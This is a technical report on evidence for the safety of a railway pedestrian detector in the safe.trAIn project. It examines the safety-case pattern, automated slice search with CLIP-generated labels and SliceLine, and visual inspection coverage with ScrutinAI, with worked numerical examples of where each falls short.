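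The requirement for Goal 3.3 is much weaker than the goal. If the analysis finds no weaknesses, *D<sub>cf</sub>* may be empty, leaving nothing to measure. If it finds some, the developers can retrain the detector on similar images and then pass. A passing score shows only that the detector performs well enough on the images in *D<sub>cf</sub>*. A requirement on how reliably the analysis finds weaknesses would fill this gap. For example, the developers could plant known weaknesses in a detector and require the analysis to find a stated share of them.

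The case study contains no threshold values or test results. Schnitzer and colleagues present it as an illustration of the method and do not claim that these metrics are enough to show the concerns are absent.

### Where slice analysis enters

Zeller and Schnitzer cite research on systematic weaknesses under the heading of data. They list six publications with methods for four concerns: biased data, inaccurate labels, insufficient representation and inappropriate splitting into training and test sets. One of the six is a Fraunhofer paper by Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, *Assessing systematic weaknesses of DNNs using counterfactuals* (2024). Zeller and Schnitzer do not say which method addresses which concern.

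They assign all six to the phase in which developers acquire and prepare data. A weak slice becomes visible only after a trained model has made errors, so this evidence has to come from a later phase. Before training, developers can count the people in dark coats in the data, but they can't yet tell whether there are enough.

Meller and colleagues sort the project's metrics differently. They list Semantic Performance Discrepancy, an automatic search for weak slices, under robustness. They put Visual Inspection Coverage, which is based on how long experts examine a model's results, under explainability and transparency. Each classification is defensible, because a weak slice can have several causes. But the claim that no serious weak slice remains does not appear under any of these headings, so no verifiable requirement covers it directly.

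The concern on the list closest to systematic weaknesses is "unreliability in corner cases". Zeller and Schnitzer write that to show they have addressed it, developers need a method for identifying the corner cases of a defined ODD and evidence that the model performs well enough on them. During operation, they also need a reliable detector for situations unlike the training data. The project could not demonstrate that it had mitigated this concern.

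A slice search could supply part of the missing method, provided the test data contain enough of the rare cases. But corner cases and weak slices only partly overlap. People in dark coats at dusk could be a weak slice, yet they are common in winter, so a team could address every corner case and still overlook them.

### What the project could not demonstrate

Zeller and Schnitzer go through all 22 concerns and state what kind of evidence each one needs:

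| Treatment | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Metrics and tests on the data or model | Discriminative data bias; inaccurate data labels; insufficient data representation; inappropriate data splitting; over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Reviews, documentation and established engineering practice | Inadequate specification of the ODD; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient documentation; inappropriate transparency to stakeholders; untrustworthy data source; missing data understanding; poor model design choices; integration issues |
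| Tests on the target hardware or in the field | AI-related hardware issues; operational data issues |
| Mitigation not demonstrated | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty concerns; data drift |
| Judged not relevant | Concept drift |

Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for the 17 concerns in the first three rows, which is a weaker result than reporting that the prototype met each requirement.

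The reasons for the four failures differ. For synthetic data, researchers can measure the gap between artificial and real images, and the partners had worked out a theoretical argument. But Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates that the problem is absent, and the project could not demonstrate it either. For corner cases, the project lacked a sufficient method.

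The other two failures reflect work that the partners did not do. To address the uncertainty concerns, developers must control several kinds of uncertainty during development and monitor them reliably in operation. Zeller and Schnitzer say that the project did not address this topic, although Meller and colleagues describe tracking uncertainty from the sensors onwards as a principle of the system's architecture. Both accounts can be true if the partners built the mechanism without showing that it was good enough. Methods exist for monitoring data drift, a change over time in what the cameras record, but the partners had not applied them to the train.

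Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss concept drift, a change in what counts as the right answer, because humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The argument is reasonable for the definition of a person. New clothing or new kinds of vehicle would still change the images, but that is data drift, one of the four concerns that remain open.

The gap in synthetic data also affects the robustness branch. Goal 3.2 relies on altered images, and Schnitzer and colleagues say that developers must justify substituting them for real conditions. If a darkened daytime photograph differs from a real image taken at dusk in a way that affects the network's output, the detector can pass the test and still fail in operation. This evidence alone therefore can't close the concern about lack of robustness, even though that concern appears in the first row of the table.

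### Whether the list is enough

The pattern assumes that AI introduces specific gaps into a conventional safety argument, and that developers close these gaps by addressing every concern on the list. Zeller and Schnitzer defend starting from a published list on the grounds that it represents the state of the art and is comparable with established methods of hazard identification. A team can also add any concern that its own use reveals. These are good reasons to use a list, which also keeps a team from forgetting known problems and gives an assessor something definite to check.

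Zeller and Schnitzer also acknowledge the main objection, that such lists "do not claim to be complete". They describe the safety case for SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, as huge and still not clearly complete. The comparison with established hazard lists is also limited, because those lists can draw on long experience with similar systems, whereas Meller and colleagues report that no product yet exists for fully automatic trains in open surroundings.

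Even if the list of concerns were complete, a detector could pass every requirement and still have a weak slice. Suppose the labels are wrong for 1% of the 100,000 people in the invented detector's training data, and the limit is 2%. Those errors could include 200 of the 1,000 people in dark coats at dusk, which is 20% of that group. The data could also contain the required minimum number of dark coats, and the detector could pass the robustness test on darkened images. It would then meet all three requirements, yet might still miss far too many people in dark coats at dusk. Schnitzer and colleagues warn more generally that breaking a concern into measurable goals can lose information.

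Slice analysis starts from the model's errors, so it can reveal a weakness whose cause is missing from the list, or one that several tolerable faults produce together. A weak slice that no listed concern explains is evidence that the list needs another entry. Developers would get more from slice analysis by using it to check the whole list than by filing it under data or robustness.

Schnitzer and colleagues say that addressing the concerns does not provide an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm, and that the landscape of concerns is one of several parts of a safety case. The 1% target therefore needs separate evidence from tests of the whole system. Zeller and Schnitzer say that a demonstration of safety must show that all the concerns have been sufficiently mitigated. The project left four open, so it did not meet its own condition.

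The wider safety strategy also includes redundancy, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring during operation. How much redundancy helps against an undiscovered weak slice depends on how the system combines its sensors. Meller and colleagues describe a mixture of two rules, one that reports an object when any single sensor detects it and one that requires several sensors to agree. If a camera misses 30% of a group and a lidar independently misses 5%, the first rule misses 1.5% of the group, which is still above the 1% target, and the second misses 33.5%. The second rule reduces false alarms but misses slightly more of the group than the camera alone.

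### How many metrics are enough

The partners identified and implemented 20 metrics. *Nachweis der Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Methoden für den autonomen Schienenverkehr*, Fraunhofer's final report by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, concludes that no established procedure exists for judging whether a given number of metrics is sufficient for a property such as explainability.

The partners discussed two ways to address this problem. One was to check whether the metrics cover all the evidence the GSN argument requires. This works only if the argument is already complete and of sufficient quality, which is in doubt when the list of concerns may be incomplete. The other was to derive the necessary metrics from standards, but current standards are too abstract to establish a definite degree of coverage.

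Counting metrics does not help much either. Weiß and colleagues counted metrics that work on similar principles as one, but often could not determine the overlap with certainty. Slice searches have the same problem. Two algorithms that use the same metadata are limited by the same gaps in it, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Early in the project, Weiß and colleagues found very few metrics for explainability. They analysed four candidates and used an anonymous survey to ask the partners which would be most useful for the safety argument. A survey is a sensible way to set priorities, but it cannot show that the chosen metrics are sufficient.

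### The trial safety case and its assessment

In work led by Fraunhofer IKS, the partners developed GSN safety cases for two components, the track detector and a fusion component that combines camera and lidar data. The project's clearest evidence about weak slices came from the pedestrian detector, on which Fraunhofer tried its automatic slice search, but that detector had no worked GSN case.

The partners did make progress on keeping evidence up to date. When developers change a model or its data, an automated process repeats the assurance steps and updates the affected parts of the safety case. This addresses the problem from KI Absicherung that retraining makes earlier slice results obsolete. But Zeller and Schnitzer note that some metrics need human judgement and that software cannot generate evidence from reviews. An expert who searches for weaknesses visually would have to start again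 after each substantial change.

The TÜV organisations carried out a trial assessment of the safety case and, according to Meller and colleagues, found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* is more critical. It describes the approach as suitable in principle but needing more complete and thorough work in many places, especially in proving that measures are as effective as claimed. The evidence was less mature than is usual for conventional software, and the system did not achieve the required detection range of 600 metres. These criticisms carry some weight because TÜV NORD was a project partner and had no obvious reason to play down the results.

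TÜV NORD adds that assessing a learned system involves less checking against fixed rules and more expert judgement of each case. An assessor of a slice search would therefore need to examine how the search works, which properties it covers and how reliable its labels are.

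## Semantic Performance Discrepancy: searching along predefined dimensions

Semantic Performance Discrepancy is the automatic slice search that Fraunhofer IAIS developed in safe.trAIn. Safety engineers first name the properties that matter, such as age or clothing colour. A program then labels every pedestrian in the test data by these properties and lists the combinations on which the detector does worst. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail and tests it on four networks.

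The search produces a ranked list of weak slices for the developer to address, with the size and error rate of each. If the list is empty, the developer needs to know which weaknesses the search could have found, and that depends on every step of the method.

### From images to a table

The engineers start with a file that describes the ODD as a set of dimensions, each with two or more attributes. The dimension "age", for example, has the attributes "young" and "adult". For pedestrians, Gannamaneni and colleagues used gender, skin colour, age, clothing colour, image blur and size in the image. They added occlusion for one set of street images and "construction worker" for the railway. They based the list on a published description of pedestrians for automated driving, which they say does not yet capture every safety-relevant feature.

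Lighting and posture are not among the predefined dimensions, so the search could not isolate the invented detector's weakness on dark coats at dusk or show that a train's detector overlooks people lying on the track.

Few image collections come with labels for such properties, and labelling a large one by hand is expensive. The program therefore uses CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP converts both into lists of numbers, so that an image's list is close to that of a text that describes it. The program cuts out each pedestrian, compares the cut-out with descriptions such as "a person wearing a red jacket", and assigns the label of the closest description. Weiß and colleagues add several wordings for each attribute and a filter that removes low-confidence labels. The filter makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves more people without one.

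CLIP is much better at some labels than others. *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023) found that it did very well on portraits of faces but worse on pedestrians in street scenes, who may be badly lit, partly hidden or in complex poses. According to Weiß and colleagues, it recognises age and gender fairly well but has trouble with details of clothing, accessories and posture. Reliable labels for posture would therefore be hard to get, even though posture would be easy to add to the file.

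Finally, the developers run the detector and record whether it found each pedestrian, usually by setting a minimum IoU. This gives them a table with one row per pedestrian, containing the pedestrian's attributes and a 0 for a detection or a 1 for a miss. The rest of the search uses only this table.

### How SliceLine scores a slice

The search itself is an existing algorithm for tables. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, designed it to find the groups of rows on which a model does worst. SliceLine first examines every slice defined by a single attribute, then every combination of two, and so on up to a maximum depth, which is the number of attributes that define a slice. It ranks the slices by a score:

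score = *α* × (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − *α*) × (*n* / slice size − 1)

Here *n* is the number of people in the table. The first part rewards a high error rate, and the second part penalises a small slice. Gannamaneni and colleagues set the weight *α*, which balances the two parts, to 0.95. They also ignore slices with less than 1% of the data and, in most of their experiments, slices with an error rate below 1.5 times the average.

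If the invented detector's data had labels for both clothing and lighting, the 1,000 people in dark coats at dusk would just reach the minimum size for a test of 100,000 pedestrians. The detector misses 30% of them, 15 times the average of 2%, so the slice scores 0.95 × 14 − 0.05 × 99 = 8.35. The slice of all 10,000 people at dusk, with a miss rate of about 4.5%, scores only 0.76. The search would rank the dark coats first, as a developer would want.

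This depends heavily on *α*. *Sliceline* (de Daran, 2025), an open-source version of the algorithm, sets it to 0.6 by default, which would give the dark-coat slice a score of −31.2. Sagadeeva and Boehm accept only slices that score above zero, so the worst weakness in the data would not appear on the list.

Even at 0.95, the rule is strict for small groups. A slice with 1% of the data scores above zero only if its error rate is more than 6.2 times the average, or above 12.4% for the invented detector. A group of 1,000 people with a miss rate of 10% would break the 5% limit in Goal 3 of the invented safety case and still not be listed. A developer using the search as evidence for such a limit should choose settings that match it, or list every slice above the limit.

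A small slice can also perform badly by chance. The method in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which *SliceLine* builds on, tests each candidate slice for statistical significance. *SliceLine* instead relies on a minimum slice size and on people inspecting the results. That is reasonable for a table of 200,000 rows, where the 1% minimum is 2,000 rows. But one of the street tests by Gannamaneni and colleagues has only about 2,200 pedestrians, so its smallest permitted slice has just over 20.

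### Correcting for wrong labels

Wrong labels usually make a weak slice look better than it is. Suppose CLIP labels 1,000 people as wearing a dark coat, but only 600 of them are. It labels another 10,000 as not wearing one, and 9,500 of these labels are right. The label precision, the share of labels that are correct, is then 0.6 for the attribute and 0.95 for its absence. The detector misses 30% of the people labeled as wearing a dark coat and 5% of those labeled as not wearing one.

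The 30% is an average over 600 people with dark coats and 400 without. If the detector finds people without dark coats more easily, its true miss rate for dark coats must be higher. Gannamaneni and colleagues calculate it from four numbers:

true slice error = (*b* × *x* − (1 − *a*) × *y*) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

In this formula, *a* and *b* are the label precisions for the attribute and for its absence, and *x* and *y* are the observed error rates in the two groups. The example gives a miss rate of (0.95 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.05) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.265 / 0.55, or about 48%, for people with dark coats. The same reasoning gives 2.7% for people without them. As a check, 60% of 48.2% plus 40% of 2.7% equals the observed 30%.

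The label precisions are also estimates. For the driving and railway data, people checked a sample of 60 labels for each attribute, so a precision of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.06. That uncertainty is tolerable in this example, where the corrected miss rate would be 53% if the true precision were 0.54 and 44% if it were 0.66.

It becomes much larger as *a* + *b* approaches 1. At exactly 1, the label gives no information about whether the person has the attribute, and the formula would divide by zero. The program marks such slices as invalid and discards them, which is sensible but leaves them unexamined. A safety case should therefore report the discarded slices alongside the weak ones, because an empty list of weak slices could mean that the labels were too poor to use.

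Checking samples by hand would take too much work for combinations of two attributes, so Gannamaneni and colleagues multiply the precisions of the single attributes. This assumes that CLIP's mistakes about one attribute are unrelated to its mistakes about the other, but a dark, blurred image could easily cause both. The program runs SliceLine once with the observed error rates and once with the corrected ones, then merges the two lists and removes duplicates.

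### When CLIP and the detector fail on the same people

The formula also assumes that the detector's errors are independent of CLIP's. Among people who really wear a dark coat, the detector must miss the same share whether or not CLIP labelled the coat correctly, and the same must hold among people without one. This is a strong assumption, because poor light and occlusion make an image harder for both networks.

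Two variations on the example show how much depends on it. Both have the same label precisions and the same observed miss rates of 30% and 5%:

- The 400 people whom CLIP wrongly labels as wearing dark coats are standing in shadow, and the detector misses 120 of them. That leaves 180 misses among the 600 correctly labelled. If the detector also misses 150 of the 500 people whose dark coats CLIP overlooked, its true miss rate for dark coats is 330 out of 1,100, or 30%.
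- The 500 people whose dark coats CLIP overlooked are the ones in shadow, and the detector misses 400 of them. It also misses 296 of the 600 correctly labelled and almost nobody without a dark coat. The true miss rate is 696 out of 1,100, or 63%.

The formula gives 48% in both cases, which overstates the weakness in the first and understates it in the second. The developer cannot tell from the table which case applies.

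Gannamaneni and colleagues found in their own experiments that independence does not always hold. Their complete equation includes two further terms that would make it exact, but calculating them requires separate detector error rates for correctly and incorrectly labelled people. They omit these terms because measuring those rates would take extensive human effort, especially for combinations of attributes. A developer could still measure them for the few most important slices. In the example, hand-labelling a few hundred people from both of CLIP's groups would distinguish a miss rate of 30% from one of 63%.

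### Tests against a search with perfect labels

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial table with 200,000 rows and nine dimensions, each with two attributes. They gave chosen slices higher error rates and then generated faulty labels at three levels of quality. Label precision was above 80% at the good level, 40–70% at the medium level and 10–40% at the bad level. They repeated the experiment 100 times at each level and compared the results with those of the same search using perfect labels.

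About 30 of the 162 possible slices were weak. With good labels, the method found nearly the same slices as the perfect-label search. At the other two levels of label quality, the uncorrected search missed many of them, and with bad labels it found only a few slices with a very strong signal. The merged list recovered most of the weak slices but included some false alarms. The corrected error rates were close to the true ones or too high, and Gannamaneni and colleagues consider overestimating the error safer than underestimating it.

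The experiment simulated CLIP's mistakes independently of the detector's, to control label quality without the influence of correlations. This favoured the correction. The good result shows that the correction works when its main assumption holds, but not whether it works in the shadow example above, where the assumption fails.

The second test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. A general image classifier had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and it succeeded on 94.4% of them. CelebA comes with labels for 40 attributes, which made a perfect-label search possible on real images. Gannamaneni and colleagues used nine dimensions, including gender, age, beard and hat.

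The top seven slices in the merged list all involved hats. The classifier often labelled these pictures "artifact", probably because it focused on the hat instead of the face. For women wearing hats, the uncorrected search estimated an error rate of 38%, and the correction raised the estimate to 61%, closer to the true rate of 69%. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%. The top slice in the uncorrected list was pale people with hats. CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin, and the correction step discarded this slice as invalid.

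Over the top 60 slices, the merged list contained every weak slice that the perfect-label search had found, again with some false alarms. This 100% recall shows only that errors in CLIP's labels did not make the search miss any of those slices, because both searches used the same nine dimensions and combined at most two attributes. If the classifier also failed on singers holding microphones, neither search could have identified microphones as the problem, and the recall would still be 100%. A safety case could easily misuse the figure by presenting it as an estimate of the search's sensitivity to weaknesses in general.

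### Three pedestrian detectors

Gannamaneni and colleagues then applied the method to three networks that detect pedestrians. Two work on street images from the BDD100k and Cityscapes datasets. The third is the pedestrian detector from safe.trAIn, which an industrial partner trained on its own data and on RailSem19, a public dataset of railway scenes. Of the five slices at the top of each list, the table shows the one with the highest corrected error rate. The average is that corrected rate minus the reported difference between the two.

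| Network and data | Average error rate | Worst listed slice | People in it | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 5.7% | Image not blurred, person partly hidden | 319 | 22.1% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adults with dark skin | 690 | 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young people with dark skin | 173 | 100% |

The railway detector fails on 64.4% of the people in its test, so its first problem is its high average failure rate. Gannamaneni and colleagues had to lower the cut-off for this network from 1.5 times the average to the average itself, because 1.5 times the average would have been almost 97%.

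Its worst slice also shows the correction failing. The reported error rate is 46 percentage points above the average, which comes to about 110% and was evidently capped at 100%. A true error rate cannot exceed 100%, so for this slice the independence assumption, the label precisions or the way they were combined must be wrong. Poor label quality is a likely cause, since only about 42% of those CLIP had labelled young were young in the sample that people checked. The uncorrected data may still point to a genuine weakness on young people, but 100% is not a reliable estimate of its size.

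The BDD100k list has a similar problem. All five slices include the attribute "not blurred", although one would expect a detector to do better on sharp images. CLIP's label precision was 0.48 for "not blurred" and 0.71 for "blurred". At these values, the correction adds 2.7 times the difference between the two observed error rates to the observed rate for "not blurred". If both precisions were 0.06 lower, the multiplier would be 8.3, and if both were 0.06 higher, it would be 1.5. The attribute could therefore appear in these slices because of labelling errors. The finding about partly hidden people is more reliable, because the occlusion labels came with the data set.

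All five slices on the Cityscapes list include dark skin. The label precisions here are 0.55 for dark skin and 0.95 for white skin, close to those in the worked example, so the correction is less extreme. A sevenfold difference between the worst slice and the average is serious enough to justify labelling these 690 people by hand. Even with perfect labels, the attribute that describes a slice may not be the cause of the errors. *Assessing systematic weaknesses of DNNs using counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2024) reports that, in simulated street scenes, the type of pedestrian figure explained the network's lower performance only in some cases.

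For Cityscapes and RailSem19, Gannamaneni and colleagues included training images in the search because these datasets are small. A network usually does better on images it was trained on, so the search could understate or miss a weakness on new images.

They also removed pedestrians who appear small in the image. These are hard for both CLIP and human labellers, and small size is so closely linked to missed detections that it would dominate the list. They add that distant people may matter less to a car. That reason does not apply to a train, which needs a long distance to stop. The safe.trAIn system was supposed to detect obstacles at 600 metres, where people appear small, so the search left out many of the people a train most needs to detect early.

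### 162 slices out of 19,682

The artificial table and the CelebA test both have nine dimensions with two attributes each. The counting method used for the twenty yes-or-no labels in the opening section gives 3^9, or 19,683, combinations. One of these ignores all nine dimensions and is therefore the whole data set, which leaves 19,682 slices.

Gannamaneni and colleagues searched to depth two. There are 18 slices with one attribute and 144 with two (36 pairs of dimensions, with four attribute combinations each). Together, these 162 slices are 0.8% of all possible slices.

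| Maximum depth | Slices examined | Share of all 19,682 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 162 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 834 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 2,850 | 14.5% |
| 9 | 19,682 | 100% |

A developer could also truthfully report that the search covered every person in the data, because each person belongs to nine of the slices with one attribute and 36 of those with two. The developer could therefore report either 100% or 0.8% coverage for the same search, and has to state in the safety case which kind of coverage the figure measures.

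The unexamined slices matter partly because a deep weakness need not show up at a shallower level. For example, a test might include 64,000 people and three unrelated attributes, such as a dark coat, an open umbrella and a position at the edge of the image, each shared by a quarter of the people. About 4,000 people would then have any given pair of attributes, and about 1,000 would have all three. Suppose the detector misses 6% of these 1,000 and 2% of everyone else.

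Each pair of attributes covers the 1,000 people who have all three attributes and 3,000 others. The detector misses 60 people in each of these two groups, so its miss rate for the pair is 3%. Its average miss rate over the whole test is about 2.06%, so the cut-off of 1.5 times the average is 3.09%. A search to depth two therefore reports nothing, even though the miss rate for people with all three attributes is 6%, above the 5% limit in Goal 3. If the detector missed only 20 of the other 3,000 people in one pair, that pair's miss rate would be 2%, exactly the average for the whole test.

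Sagadeeva and Boehm explain that as a search adds attributes, the number of people in a slice and the number of errors never increase, but the error rate, which is errors divided by people, can rise or fall. Because the two counts never increase, SliceLine can rule out whole groups of slices without examining them. It is still guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices, but only down to the chosen depth.

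The project report by Weiß and colleagues says that the search is limited to combinations of four attributes so that errors in the labels do not build up. If CLIP is right about each attribute 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, all the labels are right for 64% of people at depth two but only 41% at depth four. Computing time was not the reason for stopping at depth two, since Sagadeeva and Boehm searched a table of 192 million rows to depth six in under 45 minutes, and 19,682 slices are few by comparison.

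The project report gives four as the maximum depth the tool allows, while Gannamaneni and colleagues used a depth of two in their published experiments. A safety case that cited the maximum as the depth of a depth-two search would overstate the number of slices examined by a factor of almost 18. The open-source version of SliceLine also has a default limit of four, and *HiBug2* (2025), a related method for images, lets the developer set both a maximum depth and a minimum number of images per slice.

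Slices also get smaller as the search combines more attributes. If the attributes in each dimension are equally common and unrelated, a slice with seven attributes contains about 0.8% of the people. This is below the minimum size, so the 7,424 slices with seven or more attributes would be too small to examine, however good the labels were. Collecting more images would help only if the developers also replaced the minimum percentage with a fixed number of people.

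### What an empty list would show

If the search found nothing, the developers could claim that, given these labels, the data set contains no weak slice of this depth along these dimensions. "Weak" would mean above the chosen cut-off, and the claim would cover only slices large enough for the search to consider.

Goal 3 of the invented safety case makes a stronger claim, that no slice within the ODD has a miss rate above 5%. Its only assumption is that the metadata cover every property on which the errors depend. For this kind of search, the developers would also have to assume that no weakness appears only when three or more attributes are combined, that the labels are good enough, and that the test images represent the streets where the car will drive.

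A better safety case would replace Goal 3 with the narrower claim and argue separately for each step from there to the ODD. The developers can check some of these steps directly by labeling a random sample by hand, rerunning the search at depth three or four on that sample, and comparing the mix of conditions in the test data with records from the road. It is harder to check whether the dimensions are complete.

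### The case for dimensions chosen by people

Gannamaneni and colleagues give two reasons for accepting these restrictions. First, the results are useful because each slice is described in terms that safety experts already consider relevant. Second, developers can act on the results. A developer who learns that the network fails on women wearing hats knows which images to collect. If images are instead grouped only because a network represents them similarly, the group may have no clear description, which makes it hard to know what to add to the training data.

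These are good reasons, and they matter most after the search has found something, because a team can rate the risk of a named slice, repair the weakness and retest it. However, the search can only find weaknesses along the dimensions in the file. Gannamaneni and colleagues concede that Domino, Spotlight and SVM-FD, which search without predefined dimensions, could find more novel ones. A team could get both advantages by using both kinds of search, but it would have to examine many unclear clusters by hand.

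The paper lists several other limits. The slices are meaningful only if the labels meet a minimum quality. Descriptions of an ODD are incomplete, and the test data may not cover the conditions in which the system will operate. Both problems get worse as the ODD gets broader. The method also covers only missed pedestrians. To search for false alarms in the same way, engineers would have to describe most of the other objects that a detector might mistake for a person. For a train, these would include signals, posts and other trackside equipment, any of which could trigger an unnecessary stop.

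Weiß and colleagues warn that poor labels could also lead developers to report weaknesses that do not exist, and that this is a particular danger in safety certification. A false alarm is less serious than a missed weakness, but it can still lead a team to collect the wrong images.

safe.trAIn did not get as far as judging the slices it found. Weiß and colleagues report that the project had not defined thresholds for its metrics, so they could assess only qualitatively what each one contributed to the safety case. The list for the railway detector records that it does worse on people labelled young, but nobody had decided what error rate would be acceptable for them. Gannamaneni and colleagues recommend collecting more data for weak slices and retraining, but their experiments end with the lists.

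## Visual inspection coverage: counting hours searched without a finding

The automatic slice search in safe.trAIn could find weaknesses only along properties that engineers had named in advance. A person looking through the detector's failures may notice something that nobody listed. Fraunhofer therefore also had analysts inspect the results with a visual tool, and measured this work with a metric called visual inspection coverage. Weiß and colleagues define it as the hours analysts spent on the inspection divided by the hours expected to be necessary. If the analysts find an unacceptable weakness, the value is 0.

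With 40 expected hours, for example, an analyst who finds nothing unacceptable in 30 hours scores 0.75, and one who finds nothing in 40 hours scores 1. According to Weiß and colleagues, the metric proves, in the best case, that nobody discovered a safety-relevant weakness even with the tool's support. Because a safety case needs a claim about the detector rather than the search, it must also argue that the analysts would probably have found a serious weakness if there was one.

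### Searching with ScrutinAI

Researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn developed the tool, ScrutinAI, during KI Absicherung. *ScrutinAI* (Haedecke, Mock and Akila, 2022) describes the analyst's work as a loop. The analyst looks over the data and forms a hypothesis, for example that the detector does badly on children. The analyst then uses a text query to select the matching people from a metadata table, and examines their scores and images. The evidence may support the hypothesis, refute it or suggest a new one. At the end, the analyst reports the findings to the developers. A later journal article, *ScrutinAI* (2023), also names auditors as possible users.

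Haedecke and colleagues give an example with a pedestrian detector trained on the project's computer-generated street scenes. The analyst selected the 40 people in the highest safety category (those close to the car) whom the detector had missed although nothing was hiding them. A plot of their positions showed that all but four were at the edges of the image, where the frame cut most of them off, leaving them barely visible. Another plot revealed some large pedestrians the detector had missed, including one standing in the middle of the picture, although the detector had found people sitting in a tree or hidden behind it.

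The analyst reported a weakness on large pedestrians and also called it unfair to rate almost invisible people as the most critical cases. According to Haedecke and colleagues, both reports led to improvements in the next release. The objection is reasonable when only a person's elbow is in the picture, but a person at the edge of the image and close to the car may be about to step in front of it. When analysts use the tool to calculate visual inspection coverage, each miss they reclassify as a labelling problem also removes one reason for a value of 0.

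The choice of labels can change the result considerably. In *Using ScrutinAI for Visual Inspection of DNN Performance*, Görge, Haedecke and Mock (2023) examined a network that detects bleeding in brain scans, using four sets of labels from radiologists for the same 490 scans. The network's accuracy was 92.4% against one set and 88% against another. It detected 155 of the 161 cases in which all four sets recorded bleeding, but only 3 of the 25 in which just one did. Some of those 22 misses may be the network's errors and others a radiologist's, and Görge and colleagues describe telling them apart as a challenge.

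The same study shows what an analyst can add. The scans included 13 cases of epidural bleeding, which lies just outside the brain's tough outer membrane, and the network recognised only one. The analysts then checked its predictions for subdural bleeding, which lies just inside that membrane, and found that it had put 11 of the 13 cases in this category. A list of hits and misses would have shown that the network missed most of the epidural cases, but not that it was confusing them with subdural ones. But 13 cases are few, and the radiologists sometimes disagreed about the same distinction.

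### The railway detector scores 0

Weiß and colleagues applied the metric to a development version of the safe.trAIn pedestrian detector. They used public railway images from RailSem19 because the project's own images, from its test site in Berlin, showed only two people, too little variety for a test.

ScrutinAI begins with an overview of the whole test set, which showed that the detector found 849 of the 4,995 pedestrians (17%) and raised 69 false alarms. The 83% miss rate is higher than the 64.4% reported for the project's detector in the automatic search, probably in part because that search left out people who appear small. The value of the metric was 0.

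An analyst could reach that verdict from the overview without testing any hypotheses. The result is therefore not evidence that an inspection with ScrutinAI would reveal a subtle weakness in a good detector, as a safety case would require.

The closer inspection still produced useful details. In some images the detector found one person and missed another standing next to them. It missed several people in crowded street scenes, and in certain scenes it found nobody. Some of the false alarms were on railway equipment. Others arose because the detector's boxes around people differed in style from the labelled boxes. The automatic search could not have found either cause of false alarms, because it covers only missed pedestrians.

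The analysts gave the developers a set of borderline cases to address in the next stage of development. They told the safety engineers that the detector was weak in inner-city areas and that the ODD might have to exclude them. This would limit exposure to the weakness, but it would also restrict where the train could operate, because a regional train stops at stations in the middle of towns even if it never runs along a crowded street. The exclusion would also do little for a detector that misses most people overall.

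They also recommended having safety engineers separate people who matter for safety from those far from the track. The analysts assumed that the detector should not miss people 36 pixels tall but may miss those under 30 pixels. Weiß and colleagues acknowledge that distant people can matter too. A person who is 35 pixels tall at 100 metres is about 6 pixels tall at 600 metres. Unless the train also has a camera with a much longer lens, the 30-pixel rule can exclude distant people who matter, as the automatic search does by excluding small figures.

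The size threshold came out of the inspection, so the analysts had already seen which people the detector missed when they set it. With a better detector, a threshold chosen at that point could turn an unacceptable weakness into an acceptable one, and the metric would rise from 0 to 1 without any change to the detector.

A value of 0 can also describe very different situations. A detector that misses 83% of people gets the same score as one with a single weak slice that an analyst found in the last hour, or one that nobody has inspected. The inspection record is more informative than the score. Under *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, developers should document how far they used such a visual tool to look for weaknesses and which weaknesses they found. If the tool stays in use during operation, they should also specify what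 the analysis focuses on, which criteria identify a weakness and what they will do about the findings.

TÜV Rheinland, which assessed the trial safety case, describes another place to record such findings. Its *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025) reports that the partners added a "Section 2½" to the usual technical safety report. This section covers the uncertainties of learned components, above all dangerous faults that tests revealed but developers could not repair without causing side effects. An assessor can weigh an entry there, unlike a 0 reported on its own.

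### Arguing from ignorance

No one has yet reported a positive value of the metric for this detector. If a later version achieved a value of 1, critics could cite Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Röhrig similarly argues that engineers can prevent many systematic faults in conventional software or find them by analysis, but can discover such faults in a learned component only by testing. The safety case for a learned component therefore has to rely more heavily on tests, which can never cover every scenario.

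Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) include "arguing from ignorance" among the 33 fallacies in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. A safety case commits this fallacy when it supports a claim by citing a lack of evidence against it. In their example, safety-case writers argue that they have identified all credible hazards because there is no evidence of others, but they don't mention looking for any.

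Under their definition, however, the argument is not a fallacy if it cites a "sufficiently-exhaustive search for counter-evidence" that found none. Greenwell and colleagues applied this exception to the safety case for a Swiss radioactive-waste repository. One of their two reviewers flagged an argument from ignorance there, but both later agreed that the reasoning was not fallacious.

Someone who glances into a small, well-lit garage and sees neither a car nor a mouse has excellent evidence that there is no car but poor evidence that there is no mouse, because a glance could easily miss a mouse. Dijkstra's remark is correct about proof, but a safety case is meant to justify confidence, and a failed search can do that if it would probably have found a weakness had one existed. Visual inspection coverage records that a search took place, but judging whether the search was exhaustive enough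 requires estimating that probability.

### The probability that a weakness remains

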